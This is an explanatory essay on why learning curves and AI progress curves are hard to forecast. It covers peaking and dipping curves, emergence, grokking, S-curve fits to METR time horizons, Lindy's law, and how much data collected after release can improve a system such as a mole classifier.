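About 4% of the curves had a peak, where the error rises before it falls again. In *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, Loog and Viering (2022) trace peaks to instability, which is greatest when the amount of data matches the learner's capacity. For some learners, this happens when there are as many examples as inputs. The learner then has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the noise, and a tiny change in the data can greatly alter its weights. If the mole classifier used 500 measurements from each photograph, it might do worse with 500 photographs than with 200, and much better with 5,000. A developer who tested only the first two sizes would wrongly conclude that more photographs were harmful.

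About 7% of the curves ended with error significantly above an earlier low point. Researchers call this dipping if the error never comes back down, though some of these curves might have done so with larger datasets. According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires both that the learner cannot represent the right rule and that it optimizes something other than the score it is judged by.

For example, suppose a program computes one number for each mole. Melanomas and harmless moles are equally common. Every melanoma gets a 2. Of the harmless moles, 99% get a 0, and the other 1% get a 300 because a hair lies across the lens. The learner calculates the average for each class and assigns each new mole to the class with the nearer average.

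With ten examples of each class, there is a 90% chance that none of the harmless moles has a hair. In that case, the averages are 0 for harmless moles and 2 for melanomas, and the learner misclassifies only the rare moles with hairs. Including the samples in which a harmless mole does have a hair, its expected error is about 5%. With unlimited data, the averages become more accurate, and the one for harmless moles settles at 3. Ordinary harmless moles, at 0, are now closer to the melanomas' average of 2, so the learner classifies nearly all of them as melanomas and its error approaches 50%.

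A few perceptrons improved little for a stretch, and then their error dropped suddenly. *LCDB 1.1* describes these as the first known drops of this kind on real datasets. Before the drop, a developer would have seen a plateau with no obvious sign that it was about to end.

### Backing the current leader

Crossing curves make successive halving, a common way of choosing a learner, less reliable. A developer trains several learners on a little data, drops the worst, trains the rest on more data and repeats. The database's makers tested this method on two groups of five learners. It almost always picked the best or second-best learner in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves frequently crossed.

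*LCDB 1.1* notes from earlier studies that fitting a formula to each curve and picking the learner with the best predicted score often works no better than picking whichever learner leads at the last observed size. A leader can still be overtaken, but the formulas often fail to predict which leaders will be.

Two language-model designs, "pre-norm" and "post-norm", illustrate why. They differ in where they place normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues found that pre-norm did better at the sizes they tested. Their fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm if they fitted a separate final error for each design, but not if they assumed that both had the same one. Both versions predicted the results at a larger test size about equally well, so the predicted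 crossing depended on an assumption that the researchers could not check with their data.

For the mole classifier, the current leader is a sensible choice if the developers expect to have 25,000 photographs instead of 20,000. If they expect a million, they should keep considering a flexible learner as long as its curve is still falling faster than the leader's.

### Smooth loss, uneven skills

Language models add a further difficulty because developers train them to predict text, while users want them for other tasks, such as answering exam questions. The loss on predicting text usually falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size and training data, but performance on these downstream tasks can follow a very different curve.

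On some tasks, models below a certain size do no better than guessing, and larger models then improve sharply. Researchers call this emergence. It can come from the way a task is scored, because a score can stay near zero through most of a steady improvement in the underlying skill. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets credit only if all ten are right, and its successes at each step are independent. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of the problems. If its accuracy per step rises to 80%, it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%.

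*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* mentions a study of one model in which the jump was largely an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and a finer score made the curve smooth. Scoring does not explain every case, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites other work in which sudden improvements remained after researchers changed the score.

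Average loss can also hide progress, because most of the words it covers have nothing to do with any particular task. If one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, a model could learn arithmetic with almost no change in its average loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models with the same average loss can differ in which words they predict well, and so in what they can do.

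Models do worse on some tasks as they grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. As with the averages in the hair example, the learner may be getting better at something that the test doesn't reward. Suppose a model has to copy a famous quotation that contains a deliberate mistake. A weak model may copy it exactly, while a stronger one that has learned the usual wording may write that instead and fail. The decline may reverse as models grow further, as it has on some tasks.

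A third pattern, grokking, appears on the training curve. A network fits its training examples but keeps failing on new ones until, much later in training, its error on new cases drops abruptly to almost zero. The plateau before the drop can last 100 to 1,000 times as long as the first phase of learning, according to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*. If a network took 1,000 steps to fit its training examples, a developer might have to continue for 100,000 steps or even a million to see the improvement. Nobody would do this for every stalled network, and a flat curve doesn't show which ones would eventually improve.

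People have plateaus too, and a learner's ability can change during a plateau even though the score does not. In 1899 the psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter measured how telegraph operators learned Morse code and found stretches with no gain in speed. During these stretches, the learners were moving from recognizing single letters to recognizing whole words and then phrases.

### Does one gain predict the next?

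If some tasks were simply easier to learn than others, models that had improved quickly on a task would probably do so again. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with published results for several large language models. Google's PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the post compared each task's gain from the first size to the second with its gain from the second to the third.

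The first gain barely predicted the second. For PaLM, differences in the first gain accounted for only 4% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.04). The author also found correlations near zero for two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and on more than one collection of tasks.

Readers replied that the data were too noisy to show a pattern. Some of the tasks had only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of five points. Retraining a model from a different random start would also change its scores somewhat. One reader objected that the dozens of tasks were not independent tests, because all the gains came from the same few models. Others thought percentages were the wrong scale, since they compress differences near 0% and 100%.

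The author tried a scale that stretches both ends, and the correlation for Gopher stayed at zero. Noise alone should produce a negative correlation, because the middle model's score appears in both gains. If that model scores high on a task by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Gopher's smallest models, which were hardly better than guessing on many tasks, did show a negative correlation.

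But this answer also suggests how a zero could hide real predictability. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same from small to middle as from middle to large. Let s be the standard deviation of these true gains across tasks, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each score. The correlation between the two measured gains is then

(s² − σ²) / (s² + 2σ²).

With no true differences between tasks, this correlation is −0.5. It is zero when s equals σ, so noise could hide equally large, lasting differences in how fast tasks improve. One reader argued without the formula that a correlation near zero implied just enough signal to offset the noise. Another thought PaLM's correlation looked positive. If so, an R² of 0.04 means a correlation of 0.2, and the true gains varied about 1.3 times as much as the noise.

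The author had considered such a cancellation and thought it unlikely to happen in every comparison. This objection is fair, especially for Gopher, because the increase from 7 to 280 billion parameters probably produced gains much larger than the noise. Several readers offered an explanation that doesn't require a coincidence. If accuracy on each task rises steeply within a narrow range of model sizes, and nobody knows in advance where that range lies, few tasks will improve steeply in both intervals. A large first gain may then mean that the steep rise is over, while a small first gain may mean that it hasn't started.

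If noise is the problem, longer tests and repeated training runs would make the next gain more predictable. If steep rises are the problem, a forecaster needs models at many closely spaced sizes, and may still get no warning of a rise on tasks where every model so far has been guessing. Three model sizes are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### How many tasks improve predictably

In a 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues used a larger set of results, covering 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained many language models on different texts. They looked at how accuracy on each task changed as the loss fell, and counted a task as predictable if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple mathematical transformation of the loss.

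Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted a line closely. On others, accuracy fell, went up and down, or jumped as the loss improved. Some tasks were too noisy to show a clear line, and some had no trend. The tasks included well-known tests, so the irregular ones were not just contrived cases.

The shape of a learning curve can depend as much on the test as on the model, so the 61% figure doesn't show that those skills are inherently unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three behaved differently in each. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend appeared with a wider range. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

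The text used to measure the loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on web pages, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better on one question-answering task than models with the same loss trained on the C4 collection. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. A developer using the loss to choose training data could therefore have made opposite choices depending on which text they measured it on.

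### Forecasting tasks without a formula

Hu and colleagues gave up on finding one formula for all tasks and instead trained a neural network to forecast accuracy. Its training data were 9,504 examples of how accuracy changed during training, drawn from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, the network predicts accuracy for the rest. It uses past accuracies and how well the model being trained predicts each of 256,000 words, rather than only the average loss.

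The network's predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve fitted to the loss. The S-shaped curve had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Given two models, the network correctly predicted which would finish ahead 77% of the time, against about 64% for the S-shaped curve. It also gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges that should have contained 80% of the true accuracies contained 78%.

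Early accuracy was surprisingly informative. A version of the network given only past accuracies, not the loss, was off by an average of 2.1 points on the ten tests for which Hu and colleagues list separate results. On the same tests, the full version was off by 1.8 points and the S-shaped curve by 3.6. Irregular tasks may therefore be hard to describe with a formula but still resemble other tasks closely enough for a program to learn from those other tasks.

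This network has the same limits as the predictor that Naik and colleagues built for image recognition. It forecasts the final result of a training run, not the best result the method could reach. It also learned from thousands of earlier learning curves, which the developers of a new medical classifier would rarely have.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) compare models by their loss instead of forecasting their performance on tasks. They rely on a finding that models trained on the same data have similar skills when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. In their own experiments, accuracy on several tasks followed the same trend against loss for pre-norm and post-norm models. A developer choosing between two designs can therefore compare their losses without knowing which skills a lower loss will bring.

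This works only while the training data stay fixed. If a company releases a chatbot and later trains it on its users' conversations, the earlier relation between loss and skill may no longer hold. A developer who hopes that data collected after release will fix a weak system therefore has to measure the effect on the task itself.

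## Why early data rarely show where growth will stop

Growth that follows an S-curve speeds up, passes an inflection point and then slows towards a limit, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about how far away that limit is. When a progress curve, the record of successive systems over calendar time, climbs steeply, sceptics often say it must be the first half of an S-curve. They are almost certainly right that the growth can't go on forever, but they can't predict how good the systems will become without also knowing where the limit is.

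### The logistic equation

The best-known S-curve is the **logistic curve**, which solves the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

Here y is the level reached so far, y′ is the speed at which it is rising, L is the limit, and k is the growth rate at the very beginning. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use this equation to explain why forecasts based on S-curves so often fail. The term in brackets reduces the growth rate by only 1% when y is a hundredth of the limit, by 10% at a tenth of the limit, and by 50% at half the limit, where the inflection point lies. While y is small, the equation is therefore almost the same as y′ = ky, which describes exponential growth and does not contain L. As a result, early data determine k quite precisely but barely constrain L. After the inflection point, new measurements narrow down L but add little about k.

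Dividing both sides of the logistic equation, y′ = ky(1 − y/L), by y shows that the relative growth rate, y′/y, falls in a straight line from k when y is zero to zero when y reaches L. To estimate the limit L, a forecaster extends this line until the growth rate reaches zero. If all the measurements come from the first tenth of the range, the line has to be extended to ten times its measured length, so a small change in its slope can greatly change the estimate.

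Suppose that successive yearly versions of the mole classifier learn to name other skin conditions too. The first version recognizes 10 conditions, the second 20, and the third about 40. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact values determine it. Here, the limit is 400/(40 − y₃), where y₃ is the third version's count.

| Conditions in year 3 | Implied limit | Forecast for year 5 | Forecast for year 7 |
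|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 200 | 102 | 165 |
| 39 | 400 | 125 | 263 |
| 40 | none | 160 | 640 |

Changing the third-year count by one condition would either double the estimated limit or remove it. If the count were 41, growth would be speeding up and no logistic curve would fit.

### Curves that are identical up to halfway

The table assumes that progress follows a logistic curve exactly. Sandberg and colleagues also consider S-curves with other kinds of brake, including this family:

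y′ = k·min(1, 2 − 2y/L)·y

The "min" means that the smaller of the two values applies. While y is below half the limit L, the smaller value is 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above that point, the other value applies and steadily slows growth until it stops at L.

Two curves from this family that start at the same level with the same k, but have limits of 1 and 5, are identical until y reaches 0.5. At that point, the first is halfway to its limit and the second is only a tenth of the way. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from before then could not distinguish them. Statisticians call a quantity **identifiable** if the available data could in principle determine it, and the limit is not identifiable here. A forecaster can still fit a logistic curve to the data and get a definite limit, but that limit will come from the assumed shape of the curve. Sandberg and colleagues call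 this "spurious certainty".

Growth can slow suddenly when its early phase comes from an unusual group. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group A (10% of the people) and a large group B (the other 90%). In one epidemic, 80% of group B was immune. In the other, nobody in group B was immune, but people in that group took ten days to become infectious instead of one. Immunity in group A also differed somewhat between the two. The epidemics produced the same case numbers for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. In AI, easy tasks could be like group A. If a field solves them first, as Bar-Hillel thought had happened in machine translation, we may not be able to infer anything about the remaining tasks from how quickly it does so.

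### The inflection point that is always now

Real measurements also contain noise. Sandberg and colleagues simulated another epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as the outbreak progressed. The estimated inflection point stayed near the date of each forecast until the real one arrived. The estimated limits were therefore biased towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve reaches half its limit at its inflection point.

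Chance errors may contribute to this bias, as the skin conditions illustrate. If noise makes the latest measurement slightly too high, the fitted curve has no limit, so the forecaster has no plateau to report. If noise makes it slightly too low, the curve has a definite limit not far ahead.

Some published forecasts of when growth would stop have been badly wrong. A paper of July 2020 predicted that Covid infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide, but by the following year the true total was at least ten times that. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts fail. But they do show that a plausible reason to expect a limit, such as a finite amount of oil, isn't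 enough to predict when growth will stop.

Knowing k in advance should make it easier to estimate where a logistic curve will level off. To test this, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a curve whose limit was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the limit was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This is weaker support than it seems, because they assumed before looking at any data that every limit between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of those limits is 1, so a method that learned nothing from the measurements would also have been right on average.

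In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with different amounts of noise and different stretches of the curve missing. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each measurement is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated limit to growth will be within 20% of the true value, with 90% confidence.

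The rule applies only once the data reach the inflection point. To check that the data cover half the range, the forecaster must already know roughly where the limit is. The rule also depends on the process being logistic, as it was in the simulations.

The limit is easier to estimate when there is independent evidence about it. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and a mole classifier can't be more than 100% accurate. But such bounds are often loose. We can't tell from the 100% bound whether the classifier's successors will stop improving at 88% or 97%.

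### An S-curve fitted to AI progress

The best-known progress curve in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model itself usually works much faster than a person, so one with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in far less time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Unlike accuracy, the horizon has no fixed maximum, so it could in principle keep growing exponentially.

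Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that an S-curve described the same data at least as well. They used the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their logistic curve had its inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

The date also gives a rough idea of the limit. METR had estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the curve reached half its limit between those releases, it would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

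Ge and colleagues measured the fit by the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the curve and the estimated horizons. It was 27.37 for the S-curve and 339.93 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. As they point out, the comparison is unfair. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% error counts the same for every model. When errors are measured in minutes, a 20% error on a 150-minute horizon counts 900 times as much as a 20% error on a 5-minute one. The few newest models therefore determined almost the whole S-curve. The S-curve also had three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential.

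The S-curve missed METR's estimates by far less than their margin of error. METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350. A curve that passes within a few minutes of such an uncertain estimate is partly fitting noise. The estimate also falls far short of the 10% accuracy that Debecker and Modis's rule requires.

METR had already rejected a logistic curve, for two reasons given in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The first is that there was no evidence of a slowdown, which is a poor reason because the early part of an S-curve shows no visible slowdown either. The second is that small differences in early data can produce very different limits, and Ge and colleagues' fit turned out to be a good example.

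### Two components

Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation for the shape of the curve. They divided a model's ability into a base component, which comes from its general training, and a reasoning component, which comes from training it to work through a problem step by step before answering. The horizon is then

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

where b and r are the two components, each following its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their importance. For a model without reasoning training, r is zero.

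The fitted inflection points were November 21, 2024 for the base component and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. In this fit, gains from general training were already slowing when reasoning took over, and gains from reasoning would soon slow too. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Its mean squared error was 203.69, lower than when both components grew exponentially (2,874.67), but much higher than that of the single S-curve.

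They wrote that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They considered continued exponential growth plausible, and noted that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could sustain it. In their abstract, however, they claimed that the data do not support exponential growth, when their analysis shows only that the data also fit a non-exponential curve.

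### What METR measured next

The fit did not include an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 that METR had already published in December 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and revised this estimate from 289 minutes to 320. That is well above a limit of 200 minutes, but the range was 170 to 729, so Opus 4.5 alone could not rule out that limit.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about the time that Ge and colleagues published. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of this range, 318 minutes, is above the S-curve's limit. The new set of tasks accounts for some of the difference, since it had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%, but raising the limit by the same 55% would only take it to about 310 minutes. In May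 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The exponential forecasts were also too low. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, Opus 4.6 would have reached about seven hours, not 12. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and had given an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours.

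METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that is right, the two-component forecast has failed too, because progress did not flatten after July.

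These measurements refute two particular curves, but progress in AI could still follow an S-curve, since one with an inflection point in 2028 would look much the same today. The measurements also don't undermine Ge and colleagues' main argument that the data available in early 2026 could not determine the curve's shape, though their own fit was as fragile as the forecasts they criticized.

A consistent error in METR's human times would not explain the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in those times. Such an error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but it would shift the S-curve's limit and the later measurements by the same factor, so Opus 4.6 would still be above the limit. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could change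 more if METR had tended to give the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

Equal steps on METR's chart are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's estimates rise from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so much of the earlier growth was in the easier range below 30 minutes. Measured by difficulty, recent progress looks faster still, which makes an inflection point in 2025 even less likely.

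It is less clear whether the trend extends to work whose results are hard to check. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores from another index into horizons, but such large differences suggest that progress on one kind of task is a poor guide to progress on others.

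### Expecting a trend to last as long again

A trend's age might indicate when growth will stop, even if the shape of its curve doesn't. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander, the blogger who won the bet about image models, argues that people who have no model of the process behind a trend should use Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He also ranks Ge and colleagues first in a "hall of fame" of people who expected a trend to level off too soon, ahead of forecasters of solar power and birth rates. That ranking treats their curve as a prediction of the likely future, which is unfair given their disclaimer.

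His example is a geyser. If a visitor reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the visitor is extremely unlikely to have arrived in the last hour of its cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The rule follows from the assumption that we are equally likely to be at any point in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted t years, it will last at least s more only if we are at most t/(t + s) of the way through. The probability of that is also t/(t + s). Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so in May 2026 it was seven years old. The chance that it would last at least two more years was 7/9, and the chance that it would end sooner was 2/9, or about 22%.

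| Further years | Chance that the trend lasts at least that long |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 63 | 10% |

Seven more years is the median, so the trend is equally likely to end before or after that. Alexander writes that we might expect it to continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under this formula is infinite, because very long trends remain too likely. Squaring the probability that the trend lasts a given time produces a similar formula whose average is seven more years. The chance of an end within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median would fall to 2.9 more years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of distribution, and Alexander says he doesn't know what his choice means for AI.

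### When did the trend start?

The estimated chance that the trend will soon end also depends on the start date. Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and elsewhere in the essay he measures from the trend's last change in shape, which came later. METR's later estimates give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. If the trend is dated from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it was 1.7 years old in May 2026 and had a 54% chance of ending within two years. If it is dated from the Los Alamos chess program of 1956, the chance was 3%.

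The rule works best when a process has an obvious start and the observer arrives at an unrelated time, as with the geyser and its visitor. People tend to ask whether AI progress will continue when something such as a sudden advance or a disappointing release has drawn their attention to it, so they aren't sampling its history at random.

The forecast also depends on whether we apply this kind of rule to a trend's duration or its level. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a rule for the level. If we know only the present level, a reasonable first guess at the limit is twice that. Applied to METR's chart, this allows one more doubling. The rule for time, that a trend will last as long again as it already has, allows seven more years. At the pace of one doubling every 196 days, that is 13 doublings, which would multiply the horizon more than 8,000 times. Sandberg and colleagues distrust the level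 rule for S-curves, since most points on an S-curve are near the bottom or the top and few are near the middle. They think the time rule could help to date the inflection point if the start is known, but recommend caution.

### Are forecasters really ignorant?

Alexander recommends the rule only when forecasters know nothing about the process, and agrees that understanding the process is better. An engineer who knows how ramjets work can calculate their top speed without fitting a curve to old records. AI forecasters know some relevant facts, such as how much data centers cost and how fast companies can build them, but nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data.

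*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, uses this kind of partial knowledge to forecast that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Early in 2026, it estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributed the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small part of their computing power, but not once it used a large part. The November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so it shows no slowdown yet. But the forecast has an advantage over a fitted S-curve, because one can check its cause directly by finding out how companies divide their computing power.

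Alexander is right that someone who predicts an early end to a trend should explain why. But his rule offers little support for expecting the trend to continue for long. Even with the 2019 start date, the rule implies a less than 50% chance that the trend will last ten more years.

### Stacked S-curves

The rule also assumes that there is a single trend to time, but one curve can combine several. In Alexander's example, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it approached its limit, and then a better one replaced it. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h because, according to Alexander, nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation, which in Papert's terms was an economic barrier.

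Someone who fitted an S-curve to the speeds of propeller planes might have correctly estimated how fast such planes could go and still badly underestimated how fast aircraft would become, because the data contained no information about jets.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for abilities that multiply together. If several S-curves have the same growth rate and evenly spaced inflection points, their product keeps growing until the last one levels off, but its growth rate falls along the way. With three components, the product starts at three times the growth rate of a single one, drops to about twice that rate when the first levels off, then to the single rate, and finally to zero. METR's doubling times have become shorter, so this simple version doesn't match them. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can produce a speed-up, because reasoning contributes nothing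 until developers introduce it and then multiplies what the base model can do.

Each new component also helps some tasks more than others. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress on tasks without such checks may have continued at the old pace, in which case "AI progress" consists of at least two trends that began at different times.

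To predict how accurate the mole classifier will become, a forecaster would need to estimate how accurate the present method can get, when a better method will arrive, and whether that method will help with photographs of moles. Early scores provide some information about the first and almost none about the other two.

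## How much more data after release can add

An optimist about a weak new system does not have to rely on a fitted curve, because there is also a mechanism by which release could improve it:

1. Release brings users.
2. Their use yields data that the system can learn from.
3. These data cover the cases the system gets wrong.
4. Error falls quickly as the data grow.
5. So the gap closes.

Here "the system" means a fixed learner that the developer keeps retraining on a growing dataset. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that the accuracy the learner would approach with unlimited data is above the target. If the power law fitted to the mole classifier's three scores is right, even unlimited photographs would raise the classifier's accuracy to only 88%, closing eight of the 15 percentage points between it and the dermatologists.

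### What users supply

People tend to use a weak system only where its mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. Millions may try a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, but few dermatologists will consult a classifier that makes four times as many mistakes as they do. Family doctors might use it, but the new photographs would then come from their practices and might include few of the difficult moles that specialists see.

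The classifier also can't learn anything about melanoma from a photograph until someone finds out what the mole was. Suppose that clinics photograph 100,000 moles in the first year, of which 1,000 are melanomas, and that doctors biopsy only those the classifier flags as suspicious. If the classifier is right 80% of the time on both melanomas and harmless moles, it flags 800 melanomas and 19,800 harmless moles. The biopsies give the developer 20,600 new photographs with reliable labels, which more than doubles the original collection of 20,000. But these don't include any of the 200 melanomas the classifier missed, because doctors didn't biopsy those moles.

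The most serious weakness in the third premise is that the system's own output determines which moles get a confirmed diagnosis, so the new data are richest for the kinds of mole it already flags. If the developer assumes that every mole without a biopsy was harmless, the 200 missed melanomas enter the training set with the wrong label, and retraining reinforces the mistake. Doctors could biopsy a random sample of the 79,400 unflagged moles, but 1,000 such biopsies would find only two or three melanomas. Waiting is cheaper, since many missed melanomas will eventually grow and bring the patient back, but the label then arrives late and the delay harms the patient.

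Developers of consumer products often use customers' behavior in place of correct answers. When someone repeats a command to a voice assistant, the developer can tell that the first response failed, but not what the right one was. Clicks on search results are also ambiguous, because people tend to click the top result partly for its position. If a search engine puts a mediocre page first, the clicks may make that ranking look correct.

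Old data can also lose value as the world changes. Phone makers change their cameras, shoppers change their habits, and people ask about events that happened after the system was trained. Suppose a product collects the same amount of data every year, and data lose half their value each year. The useful total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never exceeds two years' worth of new data. The collection keeps growing, but the useful amount soon becomes almost constant.

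### How long it takes to halve the error

Suppose that none of these problems arises, and every new example is as good as the old ones. Under the power law with offset, multiplying the amount of data by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−c). To halve it, k^(−c) must equal one half, so

k = 2^(1/c).

The optimist can use the range of c that Hestness and colleagues measured, from 0.07 to 0.35. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/c) times as much data, which is about seven times as much at c = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at c = 0.07. A product that doubles its data every year would need 1/c years to do this, or about three years in the first case and 14 in the second.

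Doubling the data every year is a generous assumption. The maker of the mole classifier would have to go from 20,000 photographs to 400 million to halve the classifier's error at an exponent of 0.07. A product with a stable number of users collects a roughly constant amount of data each year. If that amount equals what it started with, the first halving at an exponent of 0.35 takes a little over six years and the second takes another 45. At 0.07, the first takes 20,000 years.

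To match the dermatologists, the mole classifier must cut its total error from 20% to 5%, which takes more than halving its reducible error. The table shows how long that cut would take for several possible final errors if the data doubled every year.

| Final error | Required fall in reducible error | Years at c = 0.35 | Years at c = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points to 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 3% | 17 points to 2 | 9 | 44 |
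| 4% | 16 points to 1 | 11 | 57 |
| 5% or more | impossible | never | never |

A five-point difference in the final error determines whether the system reaches the target in six years or never reaches it. Early scores can rarely be used to estimate the final error that precisely, so the fourth premise is much harder to establish than it sounds. Error may fall quickly for the next two years and then slow down before the system reaches the target.

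Developers can at least measure how much their own system still depends on data instead of borrowing an exponent. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, sum up a learning curve in two quantities that are more stable than the parameters of the power law. One is the present error, e. The other is what they call data-reliance, β, which they calculate from the slope of the curve at the present amount of data. With d times as much data, the error should be about

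e + (1/√d − 1)·β.

For the mole classifier, β is 9.4 points. The formula predicts an error of 17.3% with twice as many photographs, which agrees with the full power law, and 15.3% with four times as many, compared with 15.6% for the power law. With unlimited photographs, it predicts 10.6%, compared with 12% for the power law, so it is safer for planning the next data collection than for estimating the lowest error the classifier could reach. Hoiem and colleagues tested the underlying curve over similarly small increases in data. For 16 image classifiers, they used results with 25 to 200 images per category to predict the error with 400, and were typically off by 0.85 percentage points.

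### Returns to data in search and retail

Search engines should benefit from data collected after release, because every search leaves a record of what someone typed and clicked. Google has far more of these records than its rivals, but it may also have better algorithms, so its better results don't show how much the records help. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) separated the two by keeping the algorithm of a small search engine, Cliqz, fixed and changing only the amount of data it used. Human assessors rated the results.

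With enough data, the small engine's results were about as good as Google's non-personalized results, according to a 2023 version of the study by Klein and colleagues. The overall difference in quality came from rare queries, which together made up 74% of the traffic in the study. Giving the engine more data about these queries improved its results.

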